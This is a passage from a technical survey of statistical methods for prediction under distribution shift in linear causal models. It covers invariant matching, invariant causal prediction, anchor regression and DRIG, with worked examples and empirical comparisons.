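in every domain, with the same $\lambda$ and $\eta$. (With nonzero means, the relation also has an intercept.) The analyst can learn $\lambda$ and $\eta$ from labelled sources and compute $\hat X_k$ afresh in the target, since that takes only features.

Du and Xiang's smallest example has three features:

$$Y=aX_1+X_2+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X_3=Y+X_1+\varepsilon_3 .$$

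$X_1$, $X_2$ and both noises are independent, with variance 1, and only $a$ differs between domains. The causes predict $Y$ to be $aX_1+X_2$, and the effect suggests $X_3-X_1$. Both have error variance 1, so the best prediction is their average:

$$\hat Y=\tfrac12(a-1)X_1+\tfrac12X_2+\tfrac12X_3 .$$

Predicting $X_3$ from the other two features gives $\hat X_3=(a+1)X_1+X_2$, which contains the same unknown $a$. Eliminating $a$ leaves

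$$\hat Y=\tfrac12\hat X_3-X_1+\tfrac12X_3 .$$

Suppose $a=1$ in a source and $a=-3$ in the target. Regressing $X_3$ on $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the target gives the slopes $(-2,1)$. Substituting them into the relation gives $\hat Y=-2X_1+\tfrac12X_2+\tfrac12X_3$. This is the oracle predictor, and its target risk is 0.5, compared with 4.5 for OLS on the source and 17 for the source's causal coefficients.

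Predicting $X_2$ instead of $X_3$ from the other two features also yields a valid relation, but predicting $X_1$ does not, because $a$ then enters the prediction nonlinearly.

The authors' longer paper, *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, gives general conditions. If only the coefficients and the mean of the outcome equation change, the property holds when three conditions are met:

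- $S$ and $R$ both contain every cause whose coefficient changes.
- $X_k$ is not one of those causes.
- The change in the outcome equation also changes $\hat X_k$.

The last condition requires the outcome to have at least one effect among the features.

If the feature equations may change too, at least one direct effect of the outcome must have an unchanged equation and not be downstream of an effect whose equation changes. $S$ must then exclude the changed effects and everything downstream of them. The stable effect is essential in the example because the analyst would overestimate $a$ by 1 if the coefficient of $X_1$ in the equation for $X_3$ rose from 1 to 2 in the target.

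A change in the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ also breaks the relation above, because the best predictor no longer gives the causes and the effect equal weight. The weaker relation $\hat X_3-X_1=aX_1+X_2$ still holds, so the analyst can recover the new causal coefficients but not the weight to give $X_3$.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, extend the idea to categorical outcomes. Suppose there are two classes and, for a given $x$, an effect of the outcome averages 5 in class 1 and 1 in class 2 in every domain. If it averages 2 among target cases with that $x$, the probability of class 1 for those cases must be $1/4$, because $5\times\tfrac14+1\times\tfrac34=2$. Their example with three classes uses two such effects.

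### Finding the relation from several sources

One source can't determine $\lambda$ and $\eta$, because $\hat X_k$ is a linear combination of the features. In the example with $a=1$, the slopes of $\hat Y$ are $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and those of $\hat X_3$ are $(2,1,0)$, and any $\lambda$ fits these slopes with a suitable $\eta$. In a second source with $a=2$, the slopes are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(3,1,0)$. The weight on $X_1$ has risen by $\tfrac12$ in $\hat Y$ and by 1 in $\hat X_3$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Two sources are enough whenever the property holds and $\hat X_k$ differs between them (Proposition 1 of the longer paper).

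But two sources may not be enough to check that the property holds. Suppose the coefficient $c$ of $X_1$ in the equation for $X_3$ also varies. The weight on $X_1$ is then $(a-c)/2$ in $\hat Y$ and $a+c$ in $\hat X_3$. Two sources give only two points, which a straight line always fits, so the false relation appears to hold. A third source would usually give a point off that line.

The paper's algorithm tries every combination of $k$, $R$ and $S$ with $R\subseteq S$. For each, it fits both predictions separately in every source, then pools the sources and regresses the fitted values of $\hat Y_S$ on those of $\hat X_k$ and the features in $S$. It keeps the combinations that leave almost no residual and predict the outcome well. It then averages their predictions in the target. With $d$ features there are $d\,(2\cdot3^{d-1}-2^d)$ combinations, which is 30 for three features and about 143 million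 for fifteen. *Generalized Invariant Matching Property via LASSO* (2023) instead selects among the predictions $\hat X_k$ with the Lasso, a penalty that sets many regression coefficients to zero.

The search makes mistakes in finite samples. In simulations where only the outcome equation changes, more than 90% of the selected combinations meet the paper's conditions on $k$ and on $S$, but only 75% meet the condition on $R$. Combinations that fail a condition may still be valid, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The paper's error analysis assumes that the algorithm has found correct relations, and does not establish whether it finds them reliably as the samples grow.

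### When the groups are unknown

Chen and Bühlmann left the general problem of mixed causes and effects to future work, and Goddard and Xiang still describe it as open. The source data alone may not show which features are causes and which are effects. In the running example, the source data are consistent with the chain above, which has one cause and one effect, but also with accounts A and B.

Invariant matching doesn't need the groups as an input, but it needs several labelled sources and a stable effect. It can also help find the groups. *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023) uses the invariant matching property to look for the outcome's direct causes when only the outcome's equation changes. The residual methods would still need the other upstream features, which affect the outcome's effects without causing the outcome. *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm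 for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* also uses the outcome's descendants to detect a change in the outcome's equation, but it needs the whole causal graph.

It may be more practical to fit one predictor for each plausible causal account and compare them on a few labelled target cases. Kostin and colleagues study this choice for predictors fitted on different sets of features. If the source sample is large enough and the feature shift is limited, the number of labelled target cases needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the gap in target risk between the best candidate and the others. They also prove that with too few cases no method can reliably match the better of two candidates, even with unlimited source data. In the three-feature example above, the correct grouping has a lower target risk than the two wrong ones, by 2.25 and 4.73,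 so a small labelled sample could be enough. If the smaller gap were 0.0225, the analyst would need about a hundred times as many cases, but choosing that wrong grouping would barely increase the target risk.

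## Predictors that are optimal for the worst shift

Most of the methods so far adapt a predictor to one target whose features the analyst can see. Sometimes the analyst has to choose a predictor before seeing the target's features, for instance when a company sells the same diagnostic model to many hospitals. One approach is to specify a set of possible interventions and choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk, meaning the largest target risk over that set. The choice of set matters because a predictor that protects against large shifts is less accurate when the shift is small.

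### Arbitrarily large shifts in the features

If interventions can shift the noise of every feature by any amount, but the outcome equation $Y=\alpha+\omega^\top X+\varepsilon_Y$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon_Y$ stay the same, then the causal coefficient vector $\omega$ is the only slope with a finite worst-case risk.

To prove this, write the error of a linear predictor as

$$Y-\beta_0-\beta^\top X=(\alpha-\beta_0)+(\omega-\beta)^\top X+\varepsilon_Y .$$

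If $\beta=\omega$, the prediction error doesn't depend on the features, so with $\beta_0=\alpha$ the risk is always the variance $\sigma^2$ of the outcome noise, however the features shift. If $\beta\neq\omega$, adding a constant vector $a$ to the feature noise moves the features by $(I-B-b\omega^\top)^{-1}a$. That matrix is invertible, so for any number $s$ we can choose $a$ to move the features by $s(\omega-\beta)$. The average error then changes by $s\lVert\omega-\beta\rVert^2$, so the risk grows without limit as $s$ increases.

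The proof doesn't require $\varepsilon_Y$ to be independent of the features, so the result also holds when there are hidden confounders or when some features are effects of the outcome. Source OLS doesn't generally recover $\omega$ in those cases. Shen and colleagues also allow interventions on the outcome noise, as long as its second moment stays below a fixed bound.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, point out that the causal coefficients, which give this protection, may predict much worse than least squares when the shift is small or absent. In an anticausal problem these coefficients are all zero, so the predictor is a constant. Under account B of the running example, its risk is 1 in both domains, while the best linear predictor has a risk of $1/3$ in the source and $4/9$ in the target.

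The constant is optimal there because either instrument could become arbitrarily noisy, and any fixed nonzero weight on it would then make the errors unboundedly large. An analyst who could see the target features would give a noisier instrument less weight. If only the second instrument could become arbitrarily noisy, only its weight would have to equal its causal value of zero. The best slopes would then be $(1/2,0)$, as with covariance matching, and the worst-case risk would be $1/2$ instead of 1.

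### Invariant subsets of features

The causal coefficients are rarely known, but data from several labelled sources may reveal them. If the outcome equation never changes and there is no hidden confounder, the distribution of the outcome given its direct causes is the same in every domain. A set of features $S$ with this property is called an invariant set. (The definition of a conditionally invariant component runs the other way, from the outcome to the features.)

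*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposes invariant causal prediction, a method that tests each set of features for invariance across the sources and reports the features common to every set that passes. The true set of direct causes passes with high probability, and when it does, every reported feature is a direct cause.

For example, suppose the analyst had outcomes from two sources distributed like the source and target of the running example.

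| Account | Invariant sets | Features common to all of them |
|---|---|---|
| A: features cause the outcome | $\{X_1,X_2\}$ | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
| B: outcome causes the features, second one noisier | $\{X_1\}$ and the empty set | none |
| C: hidden variable disturbs second feature and outcome | none | not defined |

The method finds the right causes under accounts A and B. Under account C, no set passes, so the analyst can tell that an assumption is false. Even the empty set fails, because the variance of the outcome has risen from 1 to $4/3$.

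For prediction, the common features may be a poor choice. Under account B they leave only the constant, although $X_1$ has a stable relation to the outcome. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, instead look for the invariant set that predicts best, whether or not its members are causes. Their Theorem 1 gives a worst-case guarantee under three assumptions:

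- The distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in all the sources.
- It is also the same in the target.
- The outcome is a linear function of $X_S$ plus noise that is independent of $X_S$.

The set of possible targets contains every distribution that satisfies the second assumption and a technical condition on densities. By the theorem, regressing $Y$ on $X_S$, with zero weight on all other features, minimises the worst-case risk over this set.

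The proof constructs a target in which the other features are useless. Take any possible target with density $q$, write $x_N$ for the features outside $S$, and define a new one by

$$p(x_S,x_N,y)=q(x_S,y)\,q(x_N).$$

The outcome still has the same relation to $X_S$, so this is also a possible target. The remaining features are now independent of everything else, so no predictor that uses them can have lower risk here than the regression on $X_S$. That regression has the same risk under $p$ as under $q$. So for every possible target, there is another on which any predictor's risk is at least as high as the regression's risk on the first. Therefore no predictor can have a lower worst-case risk than the regression.

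The guarantee depends on which invariant set the analyst chooses. Under account B, the predictor $X_1/2$ has a risk of $1/2$ on every target that preserves the distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$. The constant predictor has a risk of 1 on every target that preserves the distribution of $Y$. If the first instrument deteriorates in the target, only the constant predictor's guarantee still holds.

An invariant set can also be the better choice on average. In a second result, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues add a feature $\theta Y+\eta$, where $\eta$ is independent noise and the coefficient $\theta$ varies randomly between domains with mean zero. Giving this feature a nonzero weight increases the average risk over new targets, because its association with the outcome averages to zero across domains. If the mean of $\theta$ isn't zero, the feature contains transferable information, and leaving it out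 has lower average risk than pooling the sources only if $\theta$ varies enough.

### Sources that are too few or too similar

Invariance can be tested across the sources but not in the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say that their second assumption is strong, and that they see no way to prove anything useful without one like it.

If all the sources have the same distribution, every set of features is invariant. Invariant causal prediction then reports no causes, so it can predict only a constant. The search for the most predictive invariant set selects all the features, which gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data. The constant may ignore far too many useful features, and least squares may rely far too heavily on relationships that change in the target domain. The sources provide no evidence about which predictor is better there.

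The same problem can affect a single feature. A search can exclude an effect of the outcome only if that effect changes in some way between the sources. In simulations with interventions on one, two or three of the non-causal features, the search usually excluded the features that had changed and kept the others. If one of the kept features then changes in the target, the predictor fails without warning.

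More sources generally leave fewer invariant sets. In simulations with six features and 4,000 cases per source, the search found an invariant set with more than four sources, and did about as well as a regression on the true causes with more than five. With limited data, the outcome also depends on how strict the invariance test is. A lenient test accepts every set, so the search selects all the features, while a very strict test accepts none.

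Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also try the method on yeast, using 160 measurements of normal cells and 1,479 of cells with one gene deleted. They predict the activity of one gene from ten others, then test the prediction on a cell in which one of those ten is deleted. Ordinary least squares does well in 39 problems where the deleted gene is a cause of the outcome gene. In 269 problems where the deleted gene is only correlated with the outcome gene, least squares makes large errors and predicting the mean works comparatively well. The invariant-set method gives reasonable predictions in both cases, so the user doesn't need to know in advance which one applies.

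Hidden confounders are a more basic obstacle because they may leave no invariant set. Anchor regression and DRIG allow for these confounders and protect against shifts of limited size.

### Anchor regression

An anchor is an observed variable $A$ that affects the system but isn't affected by it, such as the laboratory or time period a case comes from. The analyst needs it only in the source data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues split the prediction error into the part that $A$ predicts linearly and the rest, and penalise the first part separately. With centred variables and $P_A$ for the linear prediction from $A$, the objective is

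$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((I-P_A)(Y-\beta^\top X)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-\beta^\top X)\big)^2\big].$$

If $A$ records which source a case comes from, the first term is the variance of the errors within sources, and the second is $\gamma$ times the variance of the mean error between sources. With $\gamma=1$, the two add up to the ordinary squared error. With $\gamma=0$, the method uses only variation within sources. As $\gamma$ grows, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which uses only the variation due to the anchor.

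The objective equals a worst-case risk. In the linear SCM, every variable, including any hidden one, is a linear function of the noise $\varepsilon$ and the anchor's contribution $FA$, where the matrix $F$ holds the anchor's direct effects. The prediction error is therefore $w_\beta^\top(\varepsilon+FA)$ for some vector $w_\beta$ that depends on the slope. The anchor is independent of the noise, so the objective becomes

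$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_\beta^\top\varepsilon)^2\big]+\gamma\,w_\beta^\top F\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,F^\top w_\beta .$$

In a target where a constant shift $v$ replaces $FA$, the risk is $\mathbb{E}[(w_\beta^\top\varepsilon)^2]+(w_\beta^\top v)^2$. The largest value of this risk over the set

$$\big\{v:\ vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,F\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,F^\top\big\}$$

is exactly the objective. (Here $P\preceq Q$ means that $Q-P$ has no negative eigenvalues.) So anchor regression is optimal for shifts in the directions in which the anchor already moves the system, and $\gamma$ sets how large they can be. If the anchor affects the outcome or a hidden confounder, the set includes shifts in those variables too.

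The example has one feature $X$ and a hidden confounder $U$. In the source, $X=A+U+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2U+\varepsilon_Y$, where $A$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $U$ and both noises have variance 1. Minimising the objective gives the slope $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. In the target, a shift $t$ replaces $A$, and a slope $\beta$ has risk $(3-\beta)^2+(1+t^2)(1-\beta)^2+1$.

| Predictor | Slope | Risk at $t=0$ | Risk at $t=1.8$ | Risk at $t=5$ |
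|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation within groups only, $\gamma=0$ | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Source OLS, $\gamma=1$ | 5/3 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 9/7 | 4.02 | 4.29 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient, $\gamma\to\infty$ | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With $\gamma=5$, anchor regression minimises the worst-case risk over shifts up to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The causal coefficient has lower risk than anchor regression only for shifts beyond about 3.5.

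The causal coefficient offers no such protection if the confounder shifts instead. If the target adds $t$ to $U$, the causal coefficient has risk $5+4t^2$ and the slope 2 has risk $3+t^2$, so the causal coefficient is worse for every $t$.

The penalty in anchor regression depends only on differences in means between sources. In the running example all the means are zero, so a second source that differs only in its variances would leave the penalty at zero, and the method would return least squares on the pooled sources for every $\gamma$.

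### DRIG

Shen and colleagues propose a method that also uses changes in variance. They call it DRIG, for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. One source serves as the reference, and the others have undergone interventions. Writing $R_0$ for the risk in the reference and $R_e$ for the risk in source $e$, DRIG minimises

$$R_0(\beta)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big(R_e(\beta)-R_0(\beta)\big),$$

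where the weights $\omega_e$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. At $\gamma=0$ this is least squares on the reference, and at $\gamma=1$ it is least squares on the weighted sources. For larger $\gamma$, the objective extrapolates beyond the differences between the sources. If the sources differ only by shifts in the noise means, DRIG is the same as anchor regression.

The guarantee follows from the same argument. Let $S_e$ be the matrix of second moments of all the noise terms in source $e$, including the outcome's. Every risk has the form $w_\beta^\top S_e\,w_\beta$, so the objective is

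$$w_\beta^\top\Big[S_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S_e-S_0)\Big]w_\beta .$$

This is the worst-case risk over all targets whose noise second-moment matrix is at most the matrix in brackets, in the sense of $\preceq$. If the target's matrix equals this bound, DRIG gives the oracle slope.

DRIG makes two main assumptions. The coefficients of the SCM must be the same in every domain, so there can be no change in how strongly the outcome affects the features. The reference must also have the least noise in every direction, meaning $S_0\preceq S_e$ for every source. The analyst can check the second assumption, because it holds exactly when the second-moment matrices of the observed features and outcome satisfy the same inequality. Shen and colleagues also prove the guarantee under a weaker condition that doesn't require a single least-noisy source.

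To apply DRIG to the running example, take the original source as the reference and add a second labelled source. Under account B, let the noise variance of $X_2$ be 2 in the second source, compared with 1 in the reference and 4 in the target. The second source differs from the reference only in the variance of $X_2$, which is 3 instead of 2. For any slope, the two risks therefore differ by $\beta_2^2$. With a weight of 1 on this difference, DRIG minimises

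$$R_0(\beta)+\gamma\beta_2^2 .$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2+\gamma\end{pmatrix}\beta=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{3+2\gamma}\begin{pmatrix}1+\gamma\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table shows the risk of each slope for three sizes of shift, where the size is how much the target noise variance of $X_2$ exceeds the reference value.

| $\gamma$ | Slopes | No extra variance | Extra variance 3 | Extra variance 30 |
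|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (source OLS) | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 3.667 |
| 1 | (2/5, 1/5) | 0.360 | 0.480 | 1.560 |
| 3 | (4/9, 1/9) | 0.407 | 0.444 | 0.778 |
| 30 | (31/63, 1/63) | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.492 |
| $\to\infty$ | (1/2, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The second source adds a variance of 1 to the reference, so $\gamma$ is the ratio of the expected shift to the shift already seen. The target in account B has an extra variance of 3, and $\gamma=3$ gives its oracle slopes, $(4/9,1/9)$. The value of $\gamma$ depends on the weights. If both sources had a weight of $1/2$, the same slopes would require $\gamma=6$.

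As $\gamma$ tends to infinity, the DRIG coefficients tend to $(1/2,0)$, whereas the causal coefficients are $(0,0)$. Only $X_2$ changes between the sources, so only its weight has to equal its causal value, and DRIG sets the other weight to predict well in the reference. If the second source also had a noisier first instrument, the penalty would include $\beta_1^2$ and both weights would tend to zero. In general, DRIG recovers the causal coefficients in this limit if the interventions add noise to every feature and do not act directly on the outcome or hidden variables. A single intervened source can be enough, whereas methods that use only mean shifts need at least $p$ environments for $p$ features.

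A second labelled source can make it unnecessary to know which causal account is true, as in the model of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues. If this source has a third of the target's extra variance in $X_2$, produced by the same mechanism, the risk difference is $(\beta_2-\tfrac13)^2$ under account A, $\beta_2^2$ under account B and $(\beta_2+\tfrac13)^2$ under account C. Minimising $R_0$ plus three times this difference gives the oracle slope under each account.

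### Choosing $\gamma$ from unlabelled target data

If the analyst can see the target features, they may reveal how large the shift is. The adaptive version, DRIG-A, chooses a separate nonnegative multiplier $\tilde\omega_e$ for each source so that the extrapolated feature covariance is as close as possible to the target's. Without labelled target cases, and with centred variables, it minimises

$$\Big\lVert \Sigma_0+\sum_e\tilde\omega_e(\Sigma_e-\Sigma_0)-\Sigma_T\Big\rVert_F^2 .$$

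The multipliers replace the products $\gamma\omega_e$ in the DRIG objective. In the running example, the only entry that changes is the variance of $X_2$, so DRIG-A minimises $(2+\tilde\omega-5)^2$ and finds $\tilde\omega=3$. It therefore reaches the oracle under all three accounts without target outcomes, provided the second source comes from the same account as the target.

DRIG-A can do worse than the oracle when that proviso fails. Suppose the second instrument is only noisier in the second source, as in account B, but a hidden variable disturbs it in the target, as in account C. The features look the same, so DRIG-A still chooses 3 and returns $(4/9,1/9)$. The target risk is then 1 instead of the oracle's $7/9$. The analyst can learn the size of the shift from the feature data, but has to assume that the shift affects the outcome as the shift between the sources does.

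With few sources, even the best multipliers may also match the target covariance poorly. A further extension, DRIG-A+, replaces the single $\gamma$ with a matrix. It uses unlabelled target data to set the part of the matrix for the features, and a few labelled target cases to set one number for the outcome.

### Results on single cells and hospital patients

Shen and colleagues test DRIG on measurements of gene activity in single human cells. They select the ten most active genes and predict one of them from the other nine. The reference source has 11,485 untreated cells. Each of the ten further sources has 100 to 500 cells in which the experimenters altered one of the ten genes.

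In the test domains, the experimenters had altered a gene outside these ten. The researchers keep the 50 of these domains, out of hundreds, where least squares fitted to the untreated cells does worst. As $\gamma$ increases, DRIG's largest error over these 50 domains falls, then changes little once $\gamma$ exceeds about 5. Anchor regression shows a similar pattern but generally has larger errors, which suggests that the changes in variance are informative. Both methods also outperform group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the largest risk among the sources and so doesn't protect against larger shifts.

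Selecting the 50 domains in this way favours robust methods over the least squares baseline. The results therefore show that DRIG helps when the shift is large, but don't establish that it would help in a typical domain. The comparison with anchor regression is fairer, because the selection doesn't depend on either method's errors.

The researchers also pool the 50 domains into one target and give the adaptive methods a small labelled sample from it. DRIG-A and DRIG-A+ predict better than the methods that use only source data. DRIG-A+ also predicts better than least squares fitted to the target sample, but its advantage shrinks as the sample grows.

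A second test compares methods for predicting the heart rates of intensive-care patients two to three days after admission, from 31 features. The sources are four regions of the United States with 784 patients in total, and the target is a Boston hospital with 67. DRIG has a lower target error than least squares on the pooled sources, while anchor regression and group distributionally robust optimisation do not improve on least squares. No region satisfies the least-noise assumption, so DRIG can help without it, though 67 patients from one hospital are limited evidence.

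### Shifts that the sources never showed

DRIG can't protect against a new shift in a direction in which the sources don't differ. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study what the analyst can still achieve in that case. In their model, an additive shift moves the features, and neither the causal coefficients $\beta_c$ nor the joint distribution of the noise changes. The analyst knows an upper bound $M$ on the second moments of the target shift. If the reference source has no shift, the worst-case risk of a slope is

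$$R_0(\beta)+(\beta-\beta_c)^\top M(\beta-\beta_c).$$

Differences between the sources reveal $\beta_c$ only in the directions in which the sources shift. If $M$ includes other directions, several values of the worst-case risk are consistent with the same data. Kostin and colleagues therefore look for the predictor that minimises the maximum risk over all allowed shifts and all models that fit the sources.

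The running example shows how much this can change the answer. Keep the two sources of account B, which reveal that $X_2$ has no causal effect on the outcome, but not what effect $X_1$ has. Suppose the target could add a variance of up to 3 to $X_2$, as before, and up to 1 to $X_1$. If the unknown effect of $X_1$ lies between $-1$ and 1, the quantity to minimise is

$$R_0(\beta)+3\beta_2^2+(|\beta_1|+1)^2 .$$

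The solution is $(0,1/5)$. It drops $X_1$, the instrument that looked stable, and keeps $X_2$, which is known to become noisier. This is because the analyst knows how a shift in $X_2$ affects the outcome, but not how a shift in $X_1$ would.

| Predictor | Slopes | Worst case over the unknown effect | Risk if $X_1$ has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIG, $\gamma=3$ | (4/9, 1/9) | 2.53 | 0.64 |
| DRIG, $\gamma\to\infty$ | (1/2, 0) | 2.75 | 0.75 |
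| Constant | (0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimiser of the worst case | (0, 1/5) | 1.80 | 0.80 |

DRIG has a higher worst-case risk than the constant, and raising $\gamma$ increases it further by moving more weight onto $X_1$. The best slopes also depend on the range allowed for the unknown effect. With a narrow range around zero, they would be close to DRIG's, but with no limit, every predictor would have an infinite worst-case risk.

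Kostin and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, existing robust methods are suboptimal when the source data do not determine the worst-case risk. In their tests on gene-expression data, the predictor that accounts for the missing information generalises better than these methods, and the gap grows as more of the test data comes from environments absent from the sources.

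## How the estimators perform on simulated and real data

Chen and Bühlmann compare the matching methods on data from known linear SCMs, altered digit images and product reviews. In the simulations, they first satisfy the assumptions and then break them one at a time. The reviews are closer to ordinary practice because nobody knows their causal structure.

### Choosing penalty weights without target outcomes

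With finite samples, the estimators replace each exact constraint with a penalty. DIP, for example, minimises the source error plus $\lambda$ times the squared difference between the average predictions in the two domains. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't work for choosing $\lambda$ because it measures error in the source, which the penalty mostly increases.

They choose the largest $\lambda$ that keeps the source risk below twice its value at $\lambda=0$. This rule relies on the result that DIP has the same risk in both domains when its assumptions hold. They call the factor of two arbitrary and vary the limit across datasets.

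Two of their small examples show how much the rule's performance depends on the causal direction. When the outcome causes the features, the rule stops just short of the full constraint, and the target risk is 0.091, compared with 0.086 for exact DIP and 2.600 for source OLS. When the features cause the outcome, exact DIP has a source risk of 0.333, less than twice the 0.200 of source OLS. The rule therefore accepts any weight, and the target risk approaches 16.333 as the weight grows. Allowing the source risk to rise by only 0.01 would still give a target risk of 1.410, seven times that of source OLS.

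For CIP, they hold out some cases from every source and choose a penalty weight with a low average error on them. This is a weak test because the held-out cases come from the same sources as the rest, and a fit without a penalty already predicts them well. CIRM uses the same weight for its CIP step and then follows the DIP rule.

### Simulations from linear SCMs

Seven simulations shift the means of the noise terms. They use 5,000 cases per domain and fixed penalty weights, so they test the estimators rather than the tuning rules. The table shows how often one method had a lower target risk than another in 100 random systems. CIRM here is a weighted average over the sources, and pooled OLS is least squares on all the sources.

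| Simulation | Comparison | Wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One source, outcome causes the features | DIP against source OLS | 97 |
| Eight sources, outcome causes the features | Weighted average of DIP fits against DIP from one source | 89 |
| 14 sources, outcome also shifts, 10 of 20 features have no shift of their own | CIRM against pooled OLS | about 95 |
| One source, features cause the outcome | DIP against source OLS | 0 |
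| 14 sources, outcome and all 20 features shift | CIRM against pooled OLS | 64 |
| 14 sources, outcome shifts, some features are causes and some are effects | CIRM against pooled OLS | 64 |
| The same | CIRM on residuals, with the causes known, against pooled OLS | 96 |

The settings in the first three rows satisfy the assumptions, and those in the next three violate one. In the last row, knowing which features are causes recovers most of the lost performance.

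For the simplest case, the formulas in Theorem 1 give the size of DIP's advantage over source OLS. One simulation has three features, $b=(1,-1,3)$, and noise and shifts of variance 1. Averaged over the random shifts, the risks are 0.083 for the oracle, 0.167 for exact DIP and 0.236 for source OLS, so DIP removes a little under half of source OLS's excess risk over the oracle.

The 97 wins also depend on how large the simulated shifts are. With unlimited data, DIP beats source OLS exactly when

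$$d^\top\Omega^{-1}d>\frac{1+\kappa}{1+\kappa\sin^2\theta},$$

where $d$ is the shift in the feature noise and $\Omega$ is the covariance of that noise. In the simulation with ten features the left side averages 20, while the right side is typically about 1.1. If the interventions were a tenth as large, the left side would average 0.2. The right side is never below 1, so DIP would then lose almost every time.

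When every feature shifts, CIRM's 64 wins have a different explanation. With 14 sources and 20 features, some combinations of features are still invariant across the sources. But they aren't invariant in the target, because it shifts in directions in which the sources never differed.

Two further simulations change the noise variances, with penalty weights chosen by a stricter version of the source-risk rule. Matching means gives the same target risk as source OLS, as expected when no mean has changed. Matching the mean, standard deviation and lower quartile together lowers the risk, as does matching the whole distribution. When the outcome mean also shifts, CIRM with either of these richer penalties performs better than pooled OLS, but DIP performs much worse than pooled OLS.

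### Digits and product reviews

The image experiments test whether the theory is still useful when the linear model is only an approximation. Chen and Bühlmann start with a neural network that is 98.8% accurate on ordinary handwritten digits and refit only its last layer. They choose the largest matching weight that lowers source accuracy by no more than 1%.

In the simplest test, white patches cover different parts of the source and target images, and all digits are equally affected. DIP is more accurate on the target than the layer fitted only to the source. A second test has 11 sources, each with its own patch, and removes 80% of the target images for six of the ten digits. DIP now does worse than the pooled fit, and CIRM does better, as the theory predicts when the outcome shifts.

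Rotated digits give similar results. Matching the whole distribution helps when the source images are rotated by 10 or 30 degrees and the target images by 45. With four sources and the same removal of digits, CIP and CIRM are more accurate than the pooled fit, while DIP is less accurate. By the paper's formula, one of the four sources has exactly the target's rotation, so this test is easier than it looks. In the hardest test, source images are shifted sideways by random amounts and target images are shifted up or down. DIP is more accurate than the source fit there, but barely improves on the original network. Chen and Bühlmann plot all these accuracies without printing the values, so the rankings are clearer than the margins.

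The real-data study predicts a review's rating, from 1 to 5, from its text. The features are 482 weighted frequencies of words and word pairs. There are 10,000 reviews from each of 15 product categories, with one category as the target and the other 14 as sources. The rating and the text both express the reviewer's opinion, so neither is clearly the cause of the other. On all but one of the targets shown, DIP, CIP and CIRM fail to beat pooled OLS. When Chen and Bühlmann used 20 to 60 labelled target reviews to choose among the methods, the chosen method was never worse than pooled OLS and sometimes better. They conclude that adapting blindly can be dangerous when little is known about how the data arise.

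### Causal features against all features

In a larger study, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt test whether restricting a model to causes helps in practice. They compare feature sets on 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset has natural domains, such as groups of people with different preferred racial identities in the diabetes task.

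They sort the features by hand, using published research. The "causal" set contains only features that almost certainly affect the outcome and that the outcome is unlikely to affect. The "arguably causal" set adds plausible causes, including some that the outcome may also affect. The diabetes data have 25 features, of which 4 are causal and 17 arguably causal. The hospital mortality data have 7,491 features, of which 5 are causal and 1,445 arguably causal.

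In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both old and new domains, within error bars. They also usually lost no more accuracy in a new domain than models with fewer features. The causal set had a clearly smaller drop in accuracy only for hospital mortality, where its models simply predicted the more common outcome. Special-purpose causal methods did no better than standard models fitted on the arguably causal features.

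In a partial re-run on eight of the datasets, Reddy and colleagues found the following average accuracies in new domains, in per cent:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

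Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation of the features for which the same predictor is best in every source, and risk extrapolation penalises differences in risk between sources. For four of the five methods, most or all of the improvement over the causal set comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features lowers accuracy slightly for three methods. So the re-run is good evidence against using only a few features that are certain to be causes, but much weaker evidence against leaving out features that are clearly not causes.

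### Why more features helped

These results are consistent with the theorem that the causal coefficients are best against arbitrarily large shifts, because the shifts in the data may be mild. In account B of the running example, the causal predictor is a constant with risk 1. If the noise variance of the second instrument rises by $e$, source OLS has risk $1/3+e/9$. The constant does better only if that variance rises from 1 to more than 7.

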